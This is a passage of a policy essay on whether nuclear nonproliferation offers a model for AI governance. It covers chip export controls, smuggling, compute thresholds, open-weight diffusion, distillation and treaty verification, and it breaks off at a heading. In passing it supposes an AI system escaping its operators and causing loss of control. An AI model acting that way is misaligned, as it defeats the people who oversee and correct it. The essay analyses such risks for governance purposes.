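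The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 shows that widespread commercial use doesn't by itself rule out a treaty. Chemicals are used throughout the civilian economy, yet the convention has intrusive inspections. Vaynman and Volpe explain that armed forces kept chemical weapons in specialized units, so inspectors would learn few other military secrets, and that chemical companies pressed for limits on inspections to protect their trade secrets. The bigger obstacle for AI is that armed forces also want to use it for almost everything.

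As an alternative, Vaynman and Volpe suggest regulating how states use a technology rather than how they develop it. Other governments can observe an attack without seeing the code behind it, but they can respond only after the damage is done. That might be tolerable for a limited cyberattack, but much less so for an engineered epidemic or an AI system that nobody can stop.

### The price of restraint

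Nuclear power supplies about 9 percent of the world's electricity and 4 or 5 percent of its energy. It supplied only around 1 percent of the electricity when the NPT opened for signature in 1968, so governments settled the main rules before there was much of an industry to object.

The AI industry is already very large. Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the three months to October 25, 2026, about twice as much as a year earlier. Data centers brought in $107.6 billion of that, and net income was $65.3 billion. OpenAI and Anthropic together had reached revenue of $100 billion a year by July, according to Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). Forecasters with strong track records had expected $90 billion by the end of the year. Axios (2026) reported a higher estimate for July, about $120 billion.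 These sums overlap with Nvidia's revenue, because much of what customers pay for AI is spent on chips.

AI's current sales, though, are not far from nuclear power's. Reactors generate roughly 2,700 terawatt-hours a year, which would be worth about $190 billion at a wholesale price of $70 per megawatt-hour. Epoch AI's *An update on AI's most important number* cites an estimate of nearly $200 billion a year for the whole generative AI market. The two differ more in growth and reach. Nuclear power's share of electricity has roughly halved since the mid-1990s, while Nvidia's sales doubled in a year. Reactors also mainly produce electricity, which a country can get from gas or solar instead. AI may become a *general-purpose technology*, one that most of the economy uses, like electricity. A country that held back could then fall behind in many industries.

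Much of AI's expected value is still in the future, but investors have already paid for a share of it, so they and the companies they own have strong reasons to fight restrictions. In January 2025 the Biden administration published the AI diffusion rule, which sorted countries into three groups and regulated where companies could sell powerful AI chips and store advanced model weights (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). Critics including the Semiconductor Industry Association called the system unenforceable and said it restricted American sales in key markets, according to Turkel in *US AI Leadership Needs Smarter Controls*. The Trump administration dropped the rule in May 2025, just before it was due to take effect. National security analysts had also objected, so industry pressure is probably only part of the explanation.

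Nuclear sales created similar pressures. Miller cites studies arguing that competition led suppliers to keep lowering their export standards. But as AI Frontiers' *America First Meets Safety First* observes, the superpowers competed to sell nuclear power to developing countries and still signed arms control agreements. This is only partly encouraging, because those agreements limited missiles and warheads, and no reactor company lost a sale because of them. An agreement on frontier AI might have to restrict the product that companies are selling.

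### Who drew the nuclear line?

Röhrlich, who teaches at the University of Vienna, argues that most crises over the spread of nuclear weapons were disputes about where the line between peaceful and dangerous uses lay. She therefore thinks people get the history wrong when they reject the comparison with AI on the grounds that nuclear technology has a hard line and AI has none. Negotiators had to draw the nuclear line, and they chose the checks that governments would accept over the most foolproof ones. They also worked under great uncertainty. Several people involved in the early nuclear age doubted that anyone could stop the bomb from spreading, and it took more than a decade after the Second World War to set up the IAEA.

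The Indian test supports Röhrlich's argument, since India and its suppliers disagreed about whether a nuclear explosion could be peaceful. The 20 percent threshold for highly enriched uranium is partly a convention too, because uranium does not suddenly become usable in a bomb at that point. People negotiating over AI need not wait for scientists to discover a natural boundary.

Nuclear negotiators could bargain over uranium enrichment, which can be measured reliably. Uranium enriched to 5 percent cannot produce a nuclear explosion, and any competent laboratory that tests the same sample will get nearly the same number. AI has no equally good measure. Governments could limit the compute that developers use in training, but that gives only a rough idea of what the finished model can do. Tests for dangerous abilities measure what people worry about more directly, but the results depend on who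 runs them and how hard they try. Governments may well be able to agree on a limit for AI and then find that inspectors can't tell who has exceeded it.

### Chips for Peace

*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) proposes a version of Eisenhower's bargain for AI. The United States and its democratic allies would form the core of a group open to most other states. Members would regulate frontier AI at home to prevent catastrophes, share the benefits with countries that would otherwise miss out, and keep high-risk models away from states outside the group. Poorer members might receive subsidized access to models, computing capacity or cash. The group could expel a member that broke the rules and cut it off from advanced chips and models. O'Keefe thinks members would take this threat seriously because the United States and its allies contribute more than 90 percent of the value of the chip supply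 chain. The threat works only if chips are as controllable as enriched uranium.

Under O'Keefe's proposal, regulators would test models for dangerous capabilities instead of trying to separate civilian AI from military AI. They would leave the harmless models to each country's own laws and let companies release many of the others with safeguards. This is more practical than asking what a model is for. But it looked easier in 2024, when O'Keefe wrote that the best models gave little help to someone planning a biological attack. As models improve, more of the most profitable ones are likely to fail such tests.

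A supplier can keep more control over a shared AI model than over a reactor. Canada could not take back the CIRUS reactor, but a company that lets foreign customers use a model over the internet keeps the weights, so it can refuse dangerous requests and cut off customers who abuse the service. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, proposes that the American government support access to valuable AI applications so that other countries feel less need for frontier computing power of their own. AI's commercial value helps here, because governments will accept more conditions to get a technology they badly want.

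Many governments would still rather own the technology. Under the NPT, they have a right to peaceful nuclear technology, and access to AI that Washington can cut off is a weak substitute for a similar right. But sharing the AI technology itself risks repeating what happened with India, which used civilian nuclear aid to make a nuclear explosive. O'Keefe warns that a state could accept chips and model weights, then leave the agreement and keep them.

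A harder problem is that Chips for Peace would require more of the leading countries than the nuclear bargain did. The NPT let the established nuclear powers keep their weapons while inspectors mainly checked everyone else. O'Keefe's plan would require the United States to restrain some of its most valuable companies. He admits that governments may be lenient with their national champions or develop frontier AI themselves for security reasons, and that nobody knows whether members could verify compliance at an acceptable cost. American companies would gladly sell more AI abroad under the plan's benefit-sharing half, but would have much less reason to support the half that limits what they can build.

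## Can control of computer chips replace control of fissile material?

Under O'Keefe's Chips for Peace plan, a country that broke the rules would lose its supply of advanced chips. Many other plans for limiting who can build powerful AI also depend on controlling chips, in the hope that this can limit the spread of AI as control of enriched uranium and plutonium limited the spread of the bomb. Making the best chips is, if anything, harder than enriching uranium. But the number of chips needed to train a model of a given ability falls every year, while the amount of uranium needed for a bomb hardly changes.

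### Why fissile material is a good chokepoint

Fissile material has no known substitute. Only certain isotopes, or kinds of atom, can sustain the explosive chain reaction, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *The Civilian and Military Characteristics of Plutonium* (2021). Fissile material is also hard to make. Uranium isotopes are so alike that separating them is difficult and expensive, which makes enrichment the main barrier to producing uranium for weapons, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Fissile Materials Basics*.

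Uranium ore is much easier to get than fissile material, as General Groves's mistaken forecast about the Soviet Union showed. The more lasting obstacle to building a bomb has been the need for large, costly plants, which intelligence agencies can look for and foreign suppliers can refuse to equip.

Inspectors can also weigh fissile material. The IAEA plans its inspections around a "significant quantity", which its *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) defines as roughly the amount from which someone might be able to make a nuclear explosive, allowing for losses along the way. This is 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium.

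Some experts think these figures are too high. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, published by the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center, repeats an argument by the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, that the agency should divide them by about eight, to roughly 1 kilogram of plutonium or 3 of uranium-235. Inspectors would then have to notice much smaller losses. Still, physics limits how far even a skilled designer can reduce the amount, and ten bombs need about ten times as much material as one.

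### From the lithography machine to the data center

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) makes the fullest case that control of compute could play a role similar to control of fissile material. AI developers need data, algorithms and compute. Anyone who has data or an algorithm can copy it at almost no cost, but two people can't use the same chip's capacity at the same time, and the chip's owner can keep others from using it. Regulators can count chips and measure their speed. Large clusters also need so much electricity and cooling that they are hard to hide, although a government could put one underground or inside another industrial site.

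Sastry and colleagues' other main argument is that very few companies can make the chips. Making the most advanced ones requires machines that use extreme ultraviolet light to print circuits onto silicon. Only ASML, a Dutch company, makes these machines, and developing them took decades and billions of dollars. One customer, TSMC in Taiwan, makes most of the AI chips produced with them. TSMC works from other companies' designs, and in early 2024 one of those companies, Nvidia, had more than 90 percent of the market for data center graphics processors. Google and Amazon now design AI chips too, but they also rely on TSMC to make them.

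The finished chips go into data centers, the largest of which cost billions of dollars. Sastry and colleagues cite an estimate that only about 140 data centers in the world had the power supply typical of the largest class in 2023. They also estimate that AI chips for data centers were less than 1 percent of all high-end chips made in 2022, so a government could regulate them without affecting phones and laptops.

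The nuclear supply chain is less concentrated than the chip supply chain. Between 6 and 59 manufacturers make each of the dual-use goods that the main nuclear exporters agree to control, while some steps in the chip supply chain have only one manufacturer. Pakistan and North Korea both learned to enrich uranium, but no country, including the United States, can make the most advanced chips without foreign help.

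The comparison with uranium is loose, though, as Sastry and colleagues acknowledge. A chip is more like a centrifuge than like the uranium inside it, because it does the processing. Unlike the fissile material in a bomb, the chips that train a model do not become part of it, so they can go on to train another. Running one copy of the finished model also takes far fewer chips than training it. And chips emit no radiation that a detector at a port could pick up.

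### Smuggling, renting and copying

The defense analysts Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn think the comparison is a mistake. In *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (AI Frontiers, 2025), they describe the nuclear regime as an export cartel, which works only if its members control something that nobody can get elsewhere. They argue that AI has no such *excludable* input, meaning one that suppliers can reliably keep from others. Smugglers get around chip controls, Chinese companies may eventually learn to make their own chips, and better algorithms reduce the need for chips. Governments will also have less reason to stockpile controlled chips if models slightly behind the best are good enough for most businesses, criminals and armies.

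The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and the results partly support Horowitz and Kahn. CNAS estimated in 2025 that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The wide range is a bad sign, because IAEA safeguards would not be considered a success if the agency lost track of nuclear material on that scale.

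In 2024 American investigators began looking into Megaspeed, a Singapore data center company that had bought large numbers of Nvidia chips, according to *US Tightens Advanced AI Chip Export Restrictions On China* (2026), a report based on CNN's coverage. The investigation was part of a wider inquiry into companies suspected of diverting chips to China.

Chinese companies could also get around the controls legally by renting time abroad on the advanced Nvidia chips they could not buy, as TechSpot explains in *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware*. Enriched uranium can't be used remotely like this, because a government must physically possess it to make a bomb.

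The United States took four years to restrict Chinese companies' use of AI chips over the internet. On November 16, 2026, the Commerce Department moved to restrict exports to data centers that provide large amounts of computing to companies from countries under American arms embargoes, including China. It also required licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which it said posed an "unacceptable risk of diversion", according to *US moves to block China's remote access to AI chips* (2026), an Al Jazeera report.

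American policy has also been inconsistent. *US tightens AI chip export restrictions ahead of Trump's visit to China* (Hindustan Times, 2026) describes divisions within the administration over how to regulate overseas chip sales, especially Nvidia's. Two days after the new export rule, *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (Bloomberg, in the Deccan Chronicle, 2026) reported that the company had given up sales the government was willing to allow, whereas a nuclear supplier would not normally be stricter than its own government.

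Restricting China's chip purchases gives it more reason to make its own. Sastry and colleagues warned that controls would encourage China to build a supply chain without American involvement, and to make up for weaker chips by using more of them. Chinese factories can already make fairly advanced chips without ASML's best machines, though less efficiently. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, told Congress that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, could make at most 200,000 that year, when Nvidia was selling millions. Chinese output has probably grown since then. If it catches up, the United States will lose its ability to deny China chips, even if it stops smuggling.

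None of this quite shows that AI lacks an excludable input. Horowitz and Kahn contrast AI with scarce raw materials found in few places, but plutonium is made in reactors and enriched uranium in factories. The nuclear cartel was also trying to protect an industrial lead, and determined countries eventually got past its controls. Chips are excludable in the same limited way, at least for now. Horowitz and Kahn's stronger argument is that the number of chips developers need is falling.

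### How fast the requirement shrinks

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated how quickly better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given level of ability. They combined results from 38 benchmarks, or standard tests, into a single capability score for each of 179 models. They then assumed that a model's score, *C*, rises in a straight line with the logarithm of *F*, the number of arithmetic operations in its training:

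*C* = *k* log *F* + *b*

Here *k* measures how much extra compute helps, and *b* measures the quality of the algorithms. Developers usually improve their algorithms and buy more chips at the same time, so Ho and colleagues tried to separate the two effects by looking at three families of Meta's Llama models. The models within each family shared a training method, so differences in their scores should come mostly from compute. This gave an average *k* of 0.168. Among the leading models, *b* rose by about 0.297 a year. If *b* rises by that much and *C* stays the same, *F* can fall by a factor of exp(0.297/0.168), or about six.

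Suppose that some dangerous ability takes 10²⁶ operations to train today, and that efficiency keeps improving sixfold a year.

| Time from now | Operations needed | H100 chips for a 90-day training run | Uranium-235 in one significant quantity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 10²⁶ | 43,000 | 25 kg |
| One year | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 7,200 | 25 kg |
| Two years | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 1,200 | 25 kg |
| Three years | 4.6 × 10²³ | 200 | 25 kg |

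The chip counts assume Nvidia's H100, a 2022 design, running at 30 percent of its peak speed, as in a calculation by Sastry and colleagues. At the rental price they used, $5.60 an hour for each chip, the training run would cost about $520 million today and $2.4 million in three years. A government has a fair chance of noticing someone assemble 43,000 chips but little chance of noticing 200, which a university or a modest company might own for ordinary reasons. The disputed correction to the IAEA's quantities is a factor of eight, only slightly more than the factor by which the number of chips needed falls each year at this rate.

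The sixfold figure is very uncertain, mainly because *k* is hard to estimate. Two of the Llama families imply that efficiency improves four- or fivefold a year, while the third implies twentyfold. Including statistical error, the range is from no improvement to fiftyfold. The rate may also differ between small and large models, but Ho and colleagues did not have enough data to check.

Earlier estimates of the gain were lower, at about threefold a year in both the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025). At that rate, getting down to 200 chips would take about five years instead of three. *Mechanisms to Verify* adds that the computing power a dollar buys grows by a factor of about 1.3 a year, and concludes that to catch the same ability, inspectors would have to monitor more and more compute over time, or monitor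 a lot of it from the start.

The calculation also assumes that everyone knows the best methods. Companies now keep many of their improvements secret, so a newcomer with 200 chips might need several more years to work them out. But keeping an algorithm secret is much less reliable than locking up chips.

### Thresholds and the moving frontier

One regulatory compute threshold has already become outdated. In 2023 President Biden's executive order on AI set a reporting requirement for models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, which was more than any developer had yet used. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that most of the Claude models released that year had used less than that, including some that advanced the frontier. He said outsiders had typically overestimated the compute behind Claude,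 and that better algorithms had contributed most of the recent growth in what models can do.

Anthropic has accordingly lowered the training compute threshold it recommends. When it supported SB 53, California's law on frontier AI, it called 10²⁶ operations a starting point. Since June 2026 it has recommended 10²⁵ for large developers, according to the Chinese news site ifeng (2026), which reported comments by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, a tenfold cut offsets only about 15 months of progress. Regulators who rely on such thresholds would have to keep lowering them, and would gradually cover developers who pose no particular danger.

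On the forum LessWrong, *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) called the disclosure "really bad news" for most proposed agreements that depend on monitoring compute. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that Anthropic had described most of its models, but not all. The strongest might still have needed several times 10²⁶ operations, in which case a copycat would need a large cluster even with improved methods. Nobody outside the company can settle this without the figures for those models.

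Kaplan's disclosure weakens the case for chip control less than it seems to, because developers use compute for more than the final training run. He still describes compute as perhaps the most important resource for AI research. Researchers find better algorithms by running experiments, and some ideas show their value only at a large scale. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Josh You of Epoch AI, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. Some of that paid for serving customers, but a company that trains models so efficiently would be unlikely to spend so much if it could stay ahead without doing so.

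More efficient training doesn't necessarily help laggards catch up, either, because the leaders can use the same improvements on more chips. Sastry and colleagues therefore distinguish between a given level of ability, which gets cheaper to reach, and the ability of the best models, which will stay expensive as long as extra compute brings worthwhile gains. Horowitz and Kahn suggested in 2025 that those gains might soon end, but the leading companies' spending suggests that they expect the gains to continue.

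This makes it sensible to monitor a company's total compute as well as its largest training run. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that AI companies disclose how they divide their compute between research and other work. In its example, a company slows down by cutting research on more capable AI from 66 percent of its compute to 20 percent, while continuing to serve its customers. A more efficient algorithm would not let the company evade this limit, although it would make the remaining research more productive. The plan would still need checks that the company's rivals trusted.

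### How much time can chip control buy?

The answer depends on whether the danger comes from having better AI than a rival or from having AI good enough to do a particular kind of harm. Military advantage mostly comes from having better AI than a rival. A country with a tenth of its rival's chips will probably remain behind, even as both get more out of each chip, so export controls can preserve a lead for as long as the other side depends on imports. They can also limit how many countries and companies are at the frontier. This would make an agreement easier to negotiate, just as nuclear arms control was easier because only two governments had to settle most of the terms.

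Help with building a biological weapon is mostly of the second kind, because once a model can provide it, the existence of a better model elsewhere matters little. In the example above, chip control would keep small groups from training such a model for perhaps two or three years. The time could be shorter if someone published or stole the weights, or used the outputs of a stronger model to train a weaker one. Some specialized models need little compute from the beginning. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took less than 10²³ operations to train, so a threshold low enough to cover a dangerous model of that size would also cover much harmless science.

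Sastry and colleagues accept that controls on compute may mostly affect when an ability spreads rather than whether it does. Horowitz and Kahn likewise describe export controls as providing a window of time. The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest, and a delay of two years could help a lot if governments used it to prepare defenses. But controls on fissile material have kept most countries from building a bomb for eighty years, and nothing in the evidence on chips suggests a delay nearly that long.

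Controlling chips is still useful after a model gets out. A few chips may be enough to run one copy, but running millions of copies at once takes data centers full of them. Chip control therefore helps against dangers that depend on scale, such as an AI system that escapes its operators and tries to do large amounts of work, but it helps much less if a single copy can do the damage.

If loss of control is the main danger, the first system to cause it will probably come from a developer with a very large supply of chips. Chip control is technically most effective against such a developer, which can't easily hide its data centers or do without new hardware. But this is also where it has the least political support, because the companies with the most chips are American and the United States has used its power over the supply chain mainly to slow down China. To reduce this danger, it would have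 to use that power to restrict its own companies.

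## How much faster does AI spread than the bomb did?

Chip controls slow down anyone who wants to train a powerful model, but most users of AI never train one. They run a copy of somebody else's model or pay to use it over the internet. By comparison, the bomb spread slowly even though its main secrets leaked early too.

### Nine countries in eighty years

| Country | First test | Help from outside |
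|---|---|---|
| United States | 1945 | British and refugee scientists |
| Soviet Union | 1949 | Spies in the American project |
| Britain | 1952 | Its scientists' wartime work on the American bomb |
| France | 1960 | Some scientists' wartime work in Canada |
| China | 1964 | Soviet advisers and equipment until 1960 |
| Israel | None confirmed; probably had a bomb by the late 1960s | A French reactor |
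| India | 1974 | A Canadian reactor and American heavy water |
| Pakistan | 1998 | Stolen Dutch centrifuge designs and Chinese help |
| North Korea | 2006 | Soviet training and a research reactor |

The Soviet Union built its own atomic bomb four years after the United States did, despite strict American secrecy during the war. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who worked on the American bomb, gave Soviet intelligence detailed designs, and the first Soviet bomb was nearly a copy of the one that destroyed Nagasaki. Even with these designs, Soviet engineers needed those four years to find uranium, build a reactor and extract plutonium.

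In 1963 President John F. Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Nine have them today, and North Korea was the most recent to get them. South Africa built six bombs in secret and dismantled them around 1990.

Most countries lacked the plants to make fissile material and people with practice running them, and these were bigger obstacles than not knowing how to design a bomb. In August 1945 the American government published an outline of how it had made the bomb. In the 1960s the weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, asked a few physicists who had just finished their doctorates to design one without access to secrets, and within about three years they had a credible design. But Britain took seven years to test its own bomb, even though British scientists had worked on the American one. The Pakistani engineer Abdul Qadeer Khan left the Netherlands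 in 1975 with stolen centrifuge designs, and Pakistan needed roughly another decade before it could build a bomb.

Political efforts to stop the bomb from spreading needed the time these delays gave them. American security guarantees made a bomb less necessary for countries such as West Germany and Japan. When South Korea and Taiwan began secret work on a bomb in the 1970s, the United States, which both depended on for protection, found out and pressed them to stop. Sweden gave up its plans for a bomb as the NPT was taking shape.

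### Four ways to copy AI

AI spreads through published research, openly released weights, stolen weights and distillation. A published paper passes on only a method. Anyone can copy it for free and nobody can withdraw it, but readers still need chips, data and skilled staff to use it. That is a serious obstacle, since in 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026).

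An *open-weight model* is one whose weights anyone may download, so anyone who copies them has the finished product. The weights of Kimi K3, a 2026 model from the Chinese company Moonshot, take up 1.4 terabytes, according to the news site Forkast. Downloading them over a fast office connection would take about three hours. Using the model costs more than downloading it, because just holding it in memory would take about 18 Nvidia H100 chips, which would rent for roughly $100 an hour at $5.60 each.

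Once a developer releases a model's weights, it can't take the copies back. It also permanently loses the ability to monitor users, ban them or improve weak safeguards, according to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 analysis by the UK's AI Security Institute. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), which worked with the House committee on China to investigate American use of Chinese models, estimates that removing a model's built-in safeguards can cost as little as a few thousand dollars in computing.

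A thief who steals weights, by breaking in or recruiting an insider, gets the same kind of file. The owner may never notice, because its own copy is still there, whereas uranium missing from a vault shows up in the inventory records. In 2023 Meta shared the weights of its LLaMA model with approved researchers, and within about a week somebody posted them online. Meta asked websites to take the copies down, but many people already had them. Companies can make theft harder by limiting who can reach the weights and how much data can leave the servers. A spy agency that stole weights would have good reason to keep quiet, so outsiders can't tell how often this happens.

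*Distillation* means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. Without seeing the stronger model's weights, the copier collects a very large number of its answers and trains its own model to imitate them. This reproduces some of the stronger model's abilities and misses others. The answers are cheap. At the list price for text from Claude Opus 4.5, $25 per million tokens (words or pieces of words), a billion tokens cost $25,000. The copier must still pay for its own training. The owner of the stronger model can close suspicious accounts, but it cannot recover the answers it has already sold.

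Open-weight models are also harder to track than nuclear purchases. Airbnb uses Alibaba's Qwen models in about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and DoorDash has deployed 25 families of Chinese models, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). Neither company has paid a Chinese developer, so sales figures are a poor guide to who uses which models. Companies can also adapt a model, rename it and build it into other products.

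The chairmen of the two House committees want American developers to offer downloadable models that can compete with the Chinese ones. That would make American companies less dependent on China, but it would also increase the number of models that nobody can withdraw once people have downloaded them.

### How far behind are the copies?

On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model was about three months behind the best closed ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures this lag from the day a publicly available closed model first scored as high on an index of general ability. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. The lag has not shrunk steadily. Llama 3.1 was 71 days behind at its release in 2024, and DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days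 behind in early 2025.

In cybersecurity, the best open-weight model was six to seven months behind closed models in October 2026, by Epoch AI's measure. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that this model, GLM-5.3 from Z.ai (also called Zhipu), scored 160. OpenAI's GPT-5.4, released in March, scored 157, and its GPT-5.5, released in April, scored 162. The leading closed models had reached 171. Some of these scores rest on only a few tests.

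The two figures differ partly because Epoch AI published its comparison before the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro were available. But open-weight models also seem to be weaker at hacking than at other tasks. Kimi K3 was 95 days behind on Raschka's index when its weights came out. Yet when British and American government testers gave it a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, it reached step 17 on average, while the leading American models reached 28.5. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers, may explain the gap. American companies block many hacking requests, which would leave fewer answers to copy.

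The measured lag also depends on the test. According to the LessWrong post *How far behind are open models?*, open models trail by four to six months on public tests but by eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can prepare for a public test, so the three-month figure probably underestimates the general lag. That figure also leaves out the stronger models that companies have not released.

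The gap in hacking seems to be narrowing. AISI measured it at six to ten months through most of 2025 and at four to seven months in mid-2026. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in May 2026 that China was six to twelve months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). By September an American developer had judged GLM-5.3 comparable to Claude Mythos Preview at building exploits. Anthropic had considered Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release five months earlier.

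### The dispute over distillation

In September 2026 the American security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on a huge scale. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), the agencies said the companies had extracted billions of tokens and used middlemen to get around regional blocks, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge.

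Distillation is a standard research technique, and the American agencies call it legitimate in itself. They object to its scale, the evasion of blocks and the breach of American companies' terms. As part of their evidence, they list Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the sources for DeepSeek's R1 and V3 models, but Anthropic released it in September 2025, eight months after R1, so it could have contributed only to later versions.

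It is less clear how much of China's progress depends on distillation. The agencies infer from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns that distillation is the core of these companies' model development, but even a very large campaign might account for only part of what a model can do. The agencies say Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Moonshot announced Kimi K3 less than six weeks after Fable 5 became public, so if the agencies are right, the copying was very fast but probably affected only the last part of training.

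Distillation also keeps the follower dependent on the leader. A company could prevent others from distilling its best model by keeping it private, but it would lose the sales.

### What a developer can hold back

Moonshot tried to limit Kimi K3.1 Pro's most dangerous skill, exploiting software flaws, while keeping the model capable. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), the company found during training that the model was getting steadily better at this. Moonshot traced the improvement to security material in the training data and security exercises later in training. It removed both before the release and kept the ordinary programming tasks.

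Moonshot then tested the model on recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. A version trained without the cuts solved 90.5 percent of the tasks, and the released version solved 81 percent. Kimi K3 had solved 33.3 percent (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). Removing the material undid only about a sixth of the improvement over Kimi K3. Moonshot ran the test itself, but it had little reason to exaggerate how much hacking skill remained.

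The remaining skill probably comes from general programming ability, which Moonshot could not remove without ruining the product. Anyone with the weights can also train the model on the missing material. Leaving material out of training may work better for subjects that a commercial model doesn't need, such as how to handle dangerous viruses.

A developer can also delay releasing a model's weights. Z.ai held back those of GLM-5.3 for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

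### Is the comparison fair?

The ability to make AI has spread much less than the ability to use it, because only a small number of companies train models near the frontier. A company that downloads Kimi K3.1 Pro can't make the next Kimi, while all nine nuclear states can make their own bombs. If the few developers that release strong weights stopped, the spread would soon slow. The House Homeland Security Committee notes reports that Beijing has considered restricting foreign access to China's most advanced models. Even if releases stopped, users would keep every model they had already downloaded, whereas no nuclear power has knowingly given another country its own bomb.

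Anyone who copies a model also needs chips to run it at scale. Since 2022, about 72 percent of the world's AI computing capacity has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. The need for chips becomes less of a barrier as smaller models improve. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports an August 2025 finding that models able to run on consumer graphics chips match the best models from a year or less earlier.

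An older model may matter less if the side with the best AI usually wins. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert argued in the autumn of 2026 that GLM-5.3 had reached the level of Mythos Preview and that, more than a month after its release, little had changed. A wave of serious software flaws, nicknamed "Black October", followed. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stands by his view but admits he is nervous about it. He points out that finding a flaw is only one step in an attack, much as a design was only one step toward a bomb.

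Some attackers have completed the other steps. The House committees cite reports that the hackers who broke into several large South Korean financial institutions that autumn used a tool powered by a DeepSeek model. So far, as Lambert expected, this looks more like an increase in ordinary crime than a catastrophe, but the harm done with one generation of models is weak evidence of what people will do with the next.

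### How long a lag is long enough?

A lag helps only if people can finish responding before it ends. Defenders had about five months between Mythos Preview and GLM-5.3, which gave anyone with enough hardware similar hacking ability. That is long enough to fix many flaws in software that updates itself, but not to replace old equipment in hospitals and power stations.

Diplomats need longer to reach an agreement than AI takes to spread. The first agreements to limit Soviet and American missiles took two and a half years to negotiate, and the four-year American nuclear monopoly ended without any deal on the bomb. If governments began talks only after a dangerous model appeared, they would almost certainly still be negotiating when its open-weight equivalent came out three to seven months later.

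Governments could agree in advance that developers will hold back the weights of any model that passes a certain test of dangerous ability. Moonshot already has a loose rule of this kind. It doesn't want its open releases to extend the limits of hacking ability, and says Kimi K3.1 Pro remains behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. Governments could lengthen that gap to a year or more. Only a few developers would have to comply at first, but they are in rival countries, and each would want proof that the others were waiting.

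## Can rivals check each other's AI?

A promise to hold back a dangerous model does little to reassure a rival that can't tell whether the other side is keeping it. Nuclear negotiators faced the same problem and mostly dealt with it by limiting things that people or instruments could count. AI has some countable parts too, mainly chips and data centers. But governments worry about what a model can do, and nobody has a reliable way to measure that from outside.

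### What nuclear inspectors counted

Nuclear inspectors look for physical objects and events rather than trying to find out whether a government intends to use a bomb. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) describes how they do this under three kinds of agreement.

Under the agreements meant to stop nuclear weapons from spreading, each country declares how much nuclear material it has and where. IAEA inspectors visit the declared plants, compare the buildings with their plans, measure the material and check the results against the accounts. They also leave cameras and seals so they can tell later whether anyone has moved anything. Finding an undeclared plant is harder, and the agency relies heavily on tips from national intelligence services.

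The treaties between the United States and the Soviet Union limited weapons that were ready to use. Under the 1972 agreements, each side watched the other with satellites. Later treaties, such as the INF Treaty and START I, also required each side to list its weapons by number, type and location. The other side checked the lists with satellites and on-site inspections, and tracked missile test flights by radar. A network of about 300 stations detects nuclear explosions by picking up the waves they send through the ground, sea and air, and the particles they release.

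According to Baker, the strongest system of each kind has had no known major failure and has caught the few known attempts at serious violations. That record would not include cheating that went undetected. Earlier, weaker systems did miss violations. IAEA inspectors used to concentrate on declared plants, and Iraq came close to building a bomb at undeclared ones. The agency gained wider powers in 1997, forty years after its founding. Catching a cheater also does not necessarily save a treaty. American intelligence found that Russia was developing a missile banned by the INF Treaty, and the treaty collapsed anyway.

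### Three inspections or seven

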